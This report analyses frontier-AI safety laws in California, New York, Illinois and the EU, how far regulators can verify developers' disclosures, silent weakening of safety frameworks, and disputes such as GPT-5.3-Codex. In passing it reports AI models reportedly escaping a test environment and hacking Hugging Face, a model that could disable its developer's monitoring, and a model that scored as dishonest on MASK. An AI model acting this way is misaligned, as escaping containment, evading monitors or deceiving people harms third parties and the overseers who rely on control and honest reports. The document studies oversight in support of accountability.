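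New York is also creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law, funded by the developers. Each large developer must name a contact to receive the office's inquiries, though the law doesn't expressly require the developer to answer them. The office can write rules and consider new reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement of its ownership and contact details on file, but the specific penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day.

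The legislature had passed a stronger bill. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and required developers to publish their safety plans before releasing a model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the bill would have let the attorney general read the plans unredacted. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of these provisions to bring the law closer to California's.

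New York dropped a requirement for independent audits after heavy industry lobbying, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). An earlier version of California's SB 53 had also required yearly audits, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and under the law its governor signed in July 2026, large developers must publish frameworks and hire auditors from January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

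The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version earlier than the one the governor signed, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer could have no financial interest in the auditor and couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditor would be allowed to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, and would report on whether the developer substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. The developer would then redact the report before publishing it and sending it to the state, so an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would know more than the officials who enforce the law.

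### The EU's AI Act

The EU's main duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add other models. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes uncertainty about which incidents developers must report.

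The Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact these reports only where national security law requires it. They must also include at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each of the most relevant tests, and provide more on request. An SEC reviewer would have to ask a company for comparable evidence, such as invoices. The public may get only a summary of these reports, or nothing if the developer judges that publishing one isn't necessary to manage the risks.

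Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents and information, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they deliberately or negligently break the rules, give misleading answers to a formal request, or refuse access to a model.

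### Officials' powers compared

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers are required to file on critical safety incidents. SB 53 doesn't assign anyone to read the published frameworks and model reports. The EU's AI Office has more people for this work, but probably not many. It had more than 125 staff in total in 2025, according to the Commission's website, and they also promote AI research and enforce other parts of the AI Act.

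| Regime | Who reads the documents | Can they send questions? | Can they demand unredacted text or evidence? | Can they delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Nearly 300 staff | Yes | They see the full filing and can ask for more, but have no subpoena power | A share sale, yes; an annual report, no |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services reads incident reports and receives internal-use summaries; nobody has to read the rest | No express power | No express power | No |
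| New York, from 2027 | A new state office paid for by developers | Yes, but no express duty to answer | No express power, but the office can write rules | Not over safety; developers must file a statement to operate |
| Illinois, from 2027 (audits from 2028) | The state emergency agency, the attorney general and a private auditor | Yes, but no express duty to answer | The auditor can; the state gets a redacted report | Not over safety; developers must file a statement to operate |
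| EU | The AI Office | Yes, with fines for misleading answers | Yes, including access to the model | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

State officials have somewhat more power than the table shows. They can ask a developer for information, and one that wants good relations with the state will probably reply. State attorneys general also have general powers to investigate suspected lawbreaking, including by subpoena. But like the SEC's enforcement staff, they normally investigate only once they suspect something, and an official who sees only a redacted document may never have reason to.

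The American laws also resemble the SEC's system in that they make developers disclose how they handle risks but leave others to judge which models are good or bad. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's approach to federal securities law for this reason. A developer could therefore admit that a model was dangerous, fully comply with a lax framework, and release the model without breaking these laws. The EU can intervene in such a case because the AI Act also requires developers to reduce the risk.

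### What SEC reviewers have that AI reviewers lack

An SEC reviewer can compare two retailers' revenue because both must follow the same accounting standards. AI developers have no agreed way to measure danger. Suppose 5% of attempts to get a model's help with a weapon succeed. A developer that tries each request once will report a failure rate of about 5%. One that tries each request ten times, and counts a failure if any attempt succeeds, will report about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, assuming independent attempts). Both figures are accurate, but a reader might conclude that the second developer's model is eight times as dangerous. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but doesn't require any particular test.

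SEC reviewers also read annual accounts that an auditor has already checked. Illinois is introducing similar audits for AI developers, but its auditors will check whether a developer followed the law and its own framework, and won't have to repeat the safety tests. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

The most serious gap is the lack of a formal correction like the restatements Kubic used to count the SEC's misses. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law has no specific procedure for correcting a past model report that the developer later finds greatly understated a danger. The EU's Code of Practice comes closer, because it requires signatories to update a model report when they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. These updates go to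 the AI Office, so the Commission could eventually count its own misses, but outside researchers couldn't.

The state laws also keep much of the material secret. California exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from its public records law, and New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. None of the three requires officials to publish their correspondence with developers, so investors, customers and researchers won't know whether officials asked good questions. SEC letters seem to have improved companies' reporting only once the agency began publishing them.

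### What a misleading statement would cost

A fine deters a developer only if it is large enough and likely enough. The expected fine is

*p* × *F*

where *p* is the chance that officials detect the misleading statement and win a penalty, and *F* is the fine. Take a developer with revenue of about $16.3 billion in half a year, or $32.6 billion in a full year. The most it could pay for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Under the EU's limit of 3%, it could pay $978 million.

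| Chance of being caught and fined (*p*) | Expected fine under SB 53 | Expected fine under the EU limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $49 million |
| 11% | $110,000 | $108 million |
| 34% | $340,000 | $333 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $978 million |

SEC staff catch about 34% of the accounting errors that eventually surface, and perhaps 11% of all errors. Officials who review AI developers' disclosures have less to work with, so they may catch a smaller share of problems.

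This developer earns $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes. Suppose it could make an extra $50 million in profit by misleading the public about a test result and releasing a model a little earlier. Even if detection were certain, the SB 53 fine would be only a fiftieth of that gain. Under the EU limit, the expected fine exceeds the gain once *p* is above about 5%. Better detection can therefore strengthen deterrence in Europe, but it would do little in California without larger fines.

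The comparison makes the European system look somewhat stronger than it is. The Commission may never impose the maximum fine, and it calculates the 3% from the previous financial year's revenue, which may have been much lower for a fast-growing developer. The AI Act also lacks a general ban, like the one in California, on misleading public statements. To fine a developer for such a statement, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken another duty or misled officials who made a formal request.

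California could collect more than $1 million if a developer broke the law several times, but even $10 million for ten separate violations would be only about three hours' revenue. The good-faith defense would lower *p*. If officials detected 34% of misleading statements but defeated that defense only half the time, *p* would be 17%.

Besides being fined, a developer caught lying about a dangerous model could lose customers and staff, and its shareholders might sue. These losses could easily exceed California's fine, but they too depend on someone discovering the lie.

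### "Trust but verify"

The best argument for laws like SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and government bodies verify their claims. This "trust but verify" approach to AI first appeared in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned.

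John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually prefers light regulation, reaches a similar view after comparing the three state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A law that required a particular test for biological weapons in 2026 might well be useless by 2028, but a developer can update its framework within weeks.

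SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclose. It contains no audit requirement and no express right to see unredacted text, although Singer and colleagues write that its approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". They acknowledge part of the problem, since they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models and to ensure that officials learn enough about serious incidents. They also consider SB 53 a first step and hope that California's experience will inform later laws.

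Their report also shows how few specialists there are to do the verifying. One of its writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services, so the state has hired at least one person who knows the subject well. Another now works for Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers works for OpenAI.

Critics who find SB 53 too weak focus on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues that the state will have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". The SEC's record supports the criticism about verification, since its reviewers miss most errors even with advantages that California's officials lack.

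Other critics think the laws ask too much. Thierer objected in testimony to Congress (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*) that one or two large states could end up setting AI policy for the whole country. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. States have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

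But few of those bills deal with frontier models, and the three laws that do are so similar that a developer could use nearly the same framework in all three states. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. The difference is a nuisance, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can manage it. According to the NYU Stern Center, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the fierce lobbying against Illinois's bill.

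Perault wrote *AI Model Facts* for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. Perault thinks many transparency rules do little for users but cost small companies so much that they can't compete with large ones. That objection is reasonable for rules that cover every AI company, but weaker for the state laws, which apply only above 10²⁶ operations and require very little of developers below the revenue threshold.

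In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) questions the focus on model developers, arguing that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important and that developers can't do it alone. A hospital might use a well-tested model in a dangerous way, and the developer's safety framework wouldn't reveal it. But the hospital can't tell whether the developer hid a bad test result, so Howell's argument is more a reason to supervise both than to stop reading developers' documents.

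### Federal proposals

The federal government has no comparable disclosure law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that December, and Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act a few days later, as the National Law Review notes. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share models with the government before release so that officials can assess security risks. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a company can ignore the arrangement without legal penalty.

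Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a stronger proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, the same month. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would see unredacted material and judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, which goes further than checking whether it had kept its promises. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, could order extra audits, for example after an incident. Each day of a violation would count separately, so a developer that left a misleading statement in place for 30 days could be fined up to $30 million.

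In return, states would lose for three years the power to regulate AI model development specifically, which would probably affect all three state laws. OpenAI's own blueprint, published that June, would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, according to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

Neither plan would pass Congress easily. After the November elections, Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a strong federal system in which the government can act when private auditors fail. If a compromise kept the three-year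 ban and dropped the audits, Illinois could lose its audit requirement before the first audit took place.

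## Can a published safety policy show that a developer is breaking its word?

Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework. An official who has only public documents can check whether the framework promises anything definite, whether the developer has weakened it since the last version, and whether another document contradicts it. Researchers and campaigners have done all three and found that most frameworks commit developers to little and that revisions often weaken them. They also found a few apparent breaches, which the developers dispute.

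### Promises too vague to break

A developer that promises to "consider" pausing its work can't break that promise by carrying on. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) measured how much twelve developers had committed to in the frameworks they published after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had rated such frameworks before. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

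Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so the typical developer could triple its score by copying what its competitors already do.

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best developer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
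| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Almost all the developers had some gaps in common. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. To address the danger of people losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve gave internal auditors no role.

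An official trying to enforce a framework would struggle most with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Most developers used them for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often left unclear who would decide. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are currently better suited to a company's own planning than to outside accountability.

The scores involve a good deal of judgment. The researchers scored against an ideal framework from earlier work led by one of them, and they acknowledge that AI risk management is young compared with aviation safety. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a developer may do more or less than it has written down. A low score therefore shows that outsiders can hold a developer to very little, but it doesn't show that the developer is unsafe.

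Far less is known about whether developers keep the promises they do make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, says outside assessments of compliance have been limited so far because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard outside audit exists. It adds that the frameworks typically lack the numerical risk limits common in aviation and nuclear power.

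### Promises that change

A developer can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of the frameworks published by the same twelve developers. Zhu then examined how much of each revision a reader could learn from the developer's own explanation, such as a list of changes at the back of the document or a blog post announcing the new version.

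Zhu broke each framework into commitments, meaning statements that the developer will, intends to or may do something. Zhu then checked whether the developer had retained, strengthened, weakened or removed each commitment in the next version, or moved it to another document. Including new commitments, this produced 710 entries across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence with the same force isn't. Zhu then sorted the material changes into three groups:

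- **Announced.** The explanation tells readers what changed and in which direction. Meta had promised not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. Its list of changes states that it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** The explanation mentions the subject but not the direction or the substance. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve. It told readers only that it was adjusting the schedule to match its regulatory obligations.
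- **Silent.** The explanation doesn't identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and its list of changes didn't mention this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader couldn't identify from the explanation. It has a strict and a lenient form:

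strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Take OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI revised in April 2025. The earlier version contained 41 commitments. Zhu found 42 material changes, because new commitments count too. OpenAI weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments, strengthened two and added ten. Its list of changes had twelve items, which announced 18 of the changes and partly announced 14, leaving 10 silent. The rates are

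strict rate = (10 + 14) / 42 = 57%

lenient rate = 10 / 42 = 24%

The eight pairs for which the developer gave any explanation contained 392 material changes. The strict rate of silent changes was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for xAI because it published no explanation for any of its four revisions. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

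Of 306 changes that developers made to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Adding the 173 new commitments and counting each as a strengthening would lower that share to 48%, which is still high for documents meant to keep pace with increasingly capable models.

Weakenings were also harder to spot. By the strict standard, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, too close to show a real difference. Developers therefore mentioned the subject of a change about equally often in both cases, but were more likely to leave the change itself unclear when it was a weakening. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one dangerous level of capability as substantially speeding up AI progress, "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020 to 2024. It replaced this with a speed-up from "historical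 rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes. The people who write the explanations may just be prouder of what they added.

### How far to trust the rate

Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. Anthropic's Claude made the initial classifications and other runs of Claude checked them, although Anthropic's own policies were among the documents. The checkers mostly agreed about which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment. They agreed much less about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, and there two of the checking models fell below the level of agreement researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions.

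The lenient rate depends heavily on these judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, but it depends on how finely Zhu divided the text. It was 49% when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it.

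Eight pairs are also too few to show which kind of explanation works best. Nobody has measured the same thing in another industry, so it's hard to tell whether 64% is unusual. But Zhu published the documents and the classifications, so anyone who doubts an example can check it. That matters more to an official than the exact rate, since enforcement would depend on individual changes.

### A duty to list every change

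SB 53 requires developers to explain why they made a material change to their frameworks. Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice must also explain how their frameworks changed and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. A general remark such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" could satisfy either rule without revealing which requirements the developer relaxed.

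Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. OpenAI's list for April 2025 would have had 42 entries instead of 12. A long explanation is no substitute for such a list. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its February 2026 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0), but 67% of the material changes were still silent by the strict standard. It explained at length why it was dropping its commitment to pause development unilaterally, but didn't mention that it had also stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

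Anthropic has come closest to what Zhu wants. For five other revisions it published a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found five material changes, all visible in the redline. Anthropic's written explanations omitted one of the changes and gave only the general subject of another.

A developer's list of its policy changes would give officials information they can't get from a redline, which they can make themselves in seconds with ordinary software. A redline marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, and it doesn't show whether an ambiguous edit is meant to strengthen or weaken a promise. A list would also commit the developer to an account of its changes that officials could check. If it left out a weakened promise, an official could prove the omission by comparing the two versions of the policy, without access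 to the company's records. The list would take the developer little extra work, because its staff presumably know what they changed.

A developer could still argue that a change it left off its list wasn't material, or bury an important one among dozens of trivial entries. Regulators would need to define "material" more carefully than SB 53 does and make developers keep old versions available. The list of changes in Anthropic's separate framework for legal compliance covers four versions, but when Zhu looked, Anthropic had removed the three earlier ones from the site that hosted them. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version label. Most of these edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed its whole framework by deleting the words "match or" from its description of the models covered. The framework apparently no longer applied to models that equal the most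 capable ones but don't exceed them.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the case could become the first test of SB 53, which had been in force for about six weeks.

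The accusation rests on two OpenAI documents. The version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then in force has a table that lists the risk and the safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. For "High" cybersecurity capability, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, before "large-scale internal deployment". A model with strong hacking skills might otherwise disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it.

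The other document is OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026. In it, OpenAI announced that it was treating the model, which writes software, as its first with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. It was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this didn't prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. It also said the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools, which suggests that its staff used the model widely.

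Together, these passages look like an admission that OpenAI hadn't met its own requirement. But in a note added to the system card, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without a human directing it, a series of actions long enough to complete something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

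The dispute therefore turns on whether the requirement for misalignment safeguards applied to every High model or only to an autonomous one. The two documents contain support for both readings:

| Passage | Which side it helps |
|---|---|
| The list of safeguards for High cybersecurity models doesn't mention autonomy. | The Midas Project |
| The column describing the risk mentions models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. | OpenAI |
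| The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so each safeguard may apply only where its matching risk exists. | OpenAI |
| Another table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards in its entry on long-range autonomy, if the model also has any High capability. | The Midas Project, because the cybersecurity rule would add little if it too depended on autonomy |
| In the system card, OpenAI concedes that the framework "could give the impression" that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy. | The Midas Project, though OpenAI denies intending this |

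The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one. A reader checking what a High model required would look in the safeguards column and find no exception there. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". At least one reader had understood it that way before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability. But it adds the word "probably", which suggests that OpenAI's explanation isn't absurd.

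Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. The system card contains evidence for and against such autonomy. OpenAI writes that the model's success in simulated cyberattacks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. But when the security company Irregular gave the model attack scenarios that required planning over several stages, the model solved none of them. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

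OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The Midas Project pointed out that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have corrected the framework before the release. Instead, OpenAI explained its intention in a system card for one model, so someone who read only the framework would still have believed that the safeguards were required.

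The published documents can't establish whether the Safety Advisory Group's members had always understood the rule OpenAI's way or had found the exception only when the model was nearly ready. They also can't establish whether OpenAI had stronger safeguards than it described. An official with the power to demand records could probably learn much more, since the group's discussions might answer both questions.

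### What California did

The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing California's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. That month, Attorney General Rob Bonta was setting up a program to hold AI companies accountable, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Bonta doesn't appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. The office may never have investigated, or it may have investigated privately and either found no violation or decided that it couldn't win a case about ambiguous wording.

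Mission Local reports that Bonta did announce an investigation of OpenAI in September, but over a different matter. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico article, mentions state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, but not SB 53.

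The hack reopened the February dispute. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, writes that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. That would seem to count as long-range autonomy, so Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. The hack doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong in February, because it involved newer models.

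Critics also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. This wording, too, was open to dispute. Under one definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Johnston acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. Under the other, a model is Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI didn't tell Nolan whether its models met the standard.

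By late August, OpenAI had announced that another model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). The company said it had paused some internal work on Astra until it could add stronger security. The framework therefore seems to have affected what OpenAI did. But pausing "some internal work" may not amount to halting development, and outsiders can't tell which work stopped.

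### Does a number settle the argument?

xAI once gave its critics something more definite. In August 2025 it published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for The Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. Anyone could compare the two figures without a lawyer.

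xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for writing code. Gallagher disagrees, arguing that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf than when it only chats. An exception for coding models might have been reasonable if xAI had put it in the framework beforehand. Without one, this looks more like a broken promise than the GPT-5.3-Codex case does. Zhu found that xAI's June 2026 framework replaced the numerical limit with general criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and that xAI published no explanation of the change. A release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 would now be much harder to challenge.

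Numbers are less helpful when the promise is about work done inside the company. Google has promised to evaluate the risks again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google told The Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had also run further tests, which in its view showed that the update was safe to release. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published separate safety documentation for it.

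Gallagher suspects, based on the timing and the test scores, that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. But Google may have kept its promise by running the further tests before the launch. Without seeing any such tests, a reader can only say that the large jump in performance should have prompted an evaluation.

### Kept promises and safe models

A developer can keep its word by promising less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework to satisfy the law, while its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher complains that the framework sorts risks into levels but doesn't bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level, and thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. An official who reached the same conclusion would be enforcing the law correctly but would learn little about whether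 Anthropic's models were safe.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI announced this change in April 2025. If it used the exception, its models could become less safe without the company breaking any promise.

Weakening a framework can also be sensible. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, defended the decision to drop its commitment to pause. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models weren't capable enough to trigger them. If a bad test result would force a company to stop work while its competitors continued, its staff would have a strong reason to interpret the result generously. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure.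 But a strict promise could make test results less reliable, and anyone relying on those results would lose more from this than they gained from the promise.

A broken promise doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. OpenAI thought its monitoring showed that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. If that was right, releasing the model without the disputed safeguards may have done no harm, even if it broke the rule. There is still reason for the law to punish such a breach, since a developer that ignores its rules when they seem unnecessary may also ignore them when they are needed.

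In accounting, an independent board writes the standards that companies must follow. Gallagher wants something similar for AI and points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which the government would decide what results it wants and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. That would partly answer the objection that AI changes too fast for detailed laws, since lawmakers wouldn't write the technical standards. Until such standards exist, an official can tell a developer that it broke its own rule but has no agreed basis for saying the rule was too weak.

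## Can evaluation results and risk reports show that a model is unsafe?

Many promises in safety frameworks take effect only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, so an official enforcing them has to judge the test as well as their wording. For example, OpenAI's defense of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for this. Published results can sometimes show that a model is dangerous, but they are much worse at showing that it is safe, which is what developers mostly use them for.

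### From a test score to a claim of safety

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It writes 100 questions about laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, and the model answers 62 correctly. Ten biologists average 70 on the same questions. The developer had decided that any model matching the experts would need extra safeguards, so it concludes that this one doesn't need them and releases it with ordinary protections.

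Any of these steps could be wrong. The questions may leave out the hardest parts of making a weapon, which are often practical and difficult to test in writing. The model may also have seen some of the questions during training, which would inflate its score. An inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge, but safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests.

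A reader also needs to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's full ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Suppose the model refused to answer 20 of the questions because of its safety training, and the developer marked those answers wrong. The model got 62 of the other 80 right, or about 78%, which is higher than the biologists' score. Anyone who found a way around the refusals could get help from the model at that higher level. The score might rise further if the model could search the internet or try each question several times.

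The human baseline is also uncertain. If the ten biologists' scores typically differed from their average by 15 points, the true average for such experts could be anywhere from about 59 to 81. The biologists may also have spent ten minutes on a question that someone making a weapon could work on for weeks. A model that knows less than an expert could still greatly help a beginner, so a reader would want to know why the developer chose the experts' average as its threshold, and whether it did so before seeing the model's score.

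Finally, the developer may have tested an early version of the model and then trained it for another month before release.

A high score is usually easier to interpret than a low one. If a model solves new problems that stump experts, it has the ability being tested, even if the developer made little effort to draw it out. A low score could mean that the model is harmless or that the developer didn't try hard enough. But a high score doesn't prove that releasing the model is unsafe, because good safeguards might stop people from using the ability.

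Tests also stop being informative when models become too good at them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to half. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR doesn't give precise estimates for models above that level. If a model solved four of those five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such work would run from 28% to more than 99%. Newer models have made the problem worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

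A developer whose tests have stopped working has to rely on staff surveys, productivity figures and its own judgment, which are harder for an outsider to check than test results.

### What published evaluations leave out

Readers can check a developer's reasoning only if the developer publishes the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological danger. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, including how a test relates to a real threat and how the developer interpreted the result. The standard also includes examples of good reporting. The researchers wrote it because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge whether an evaluation was rigorous.

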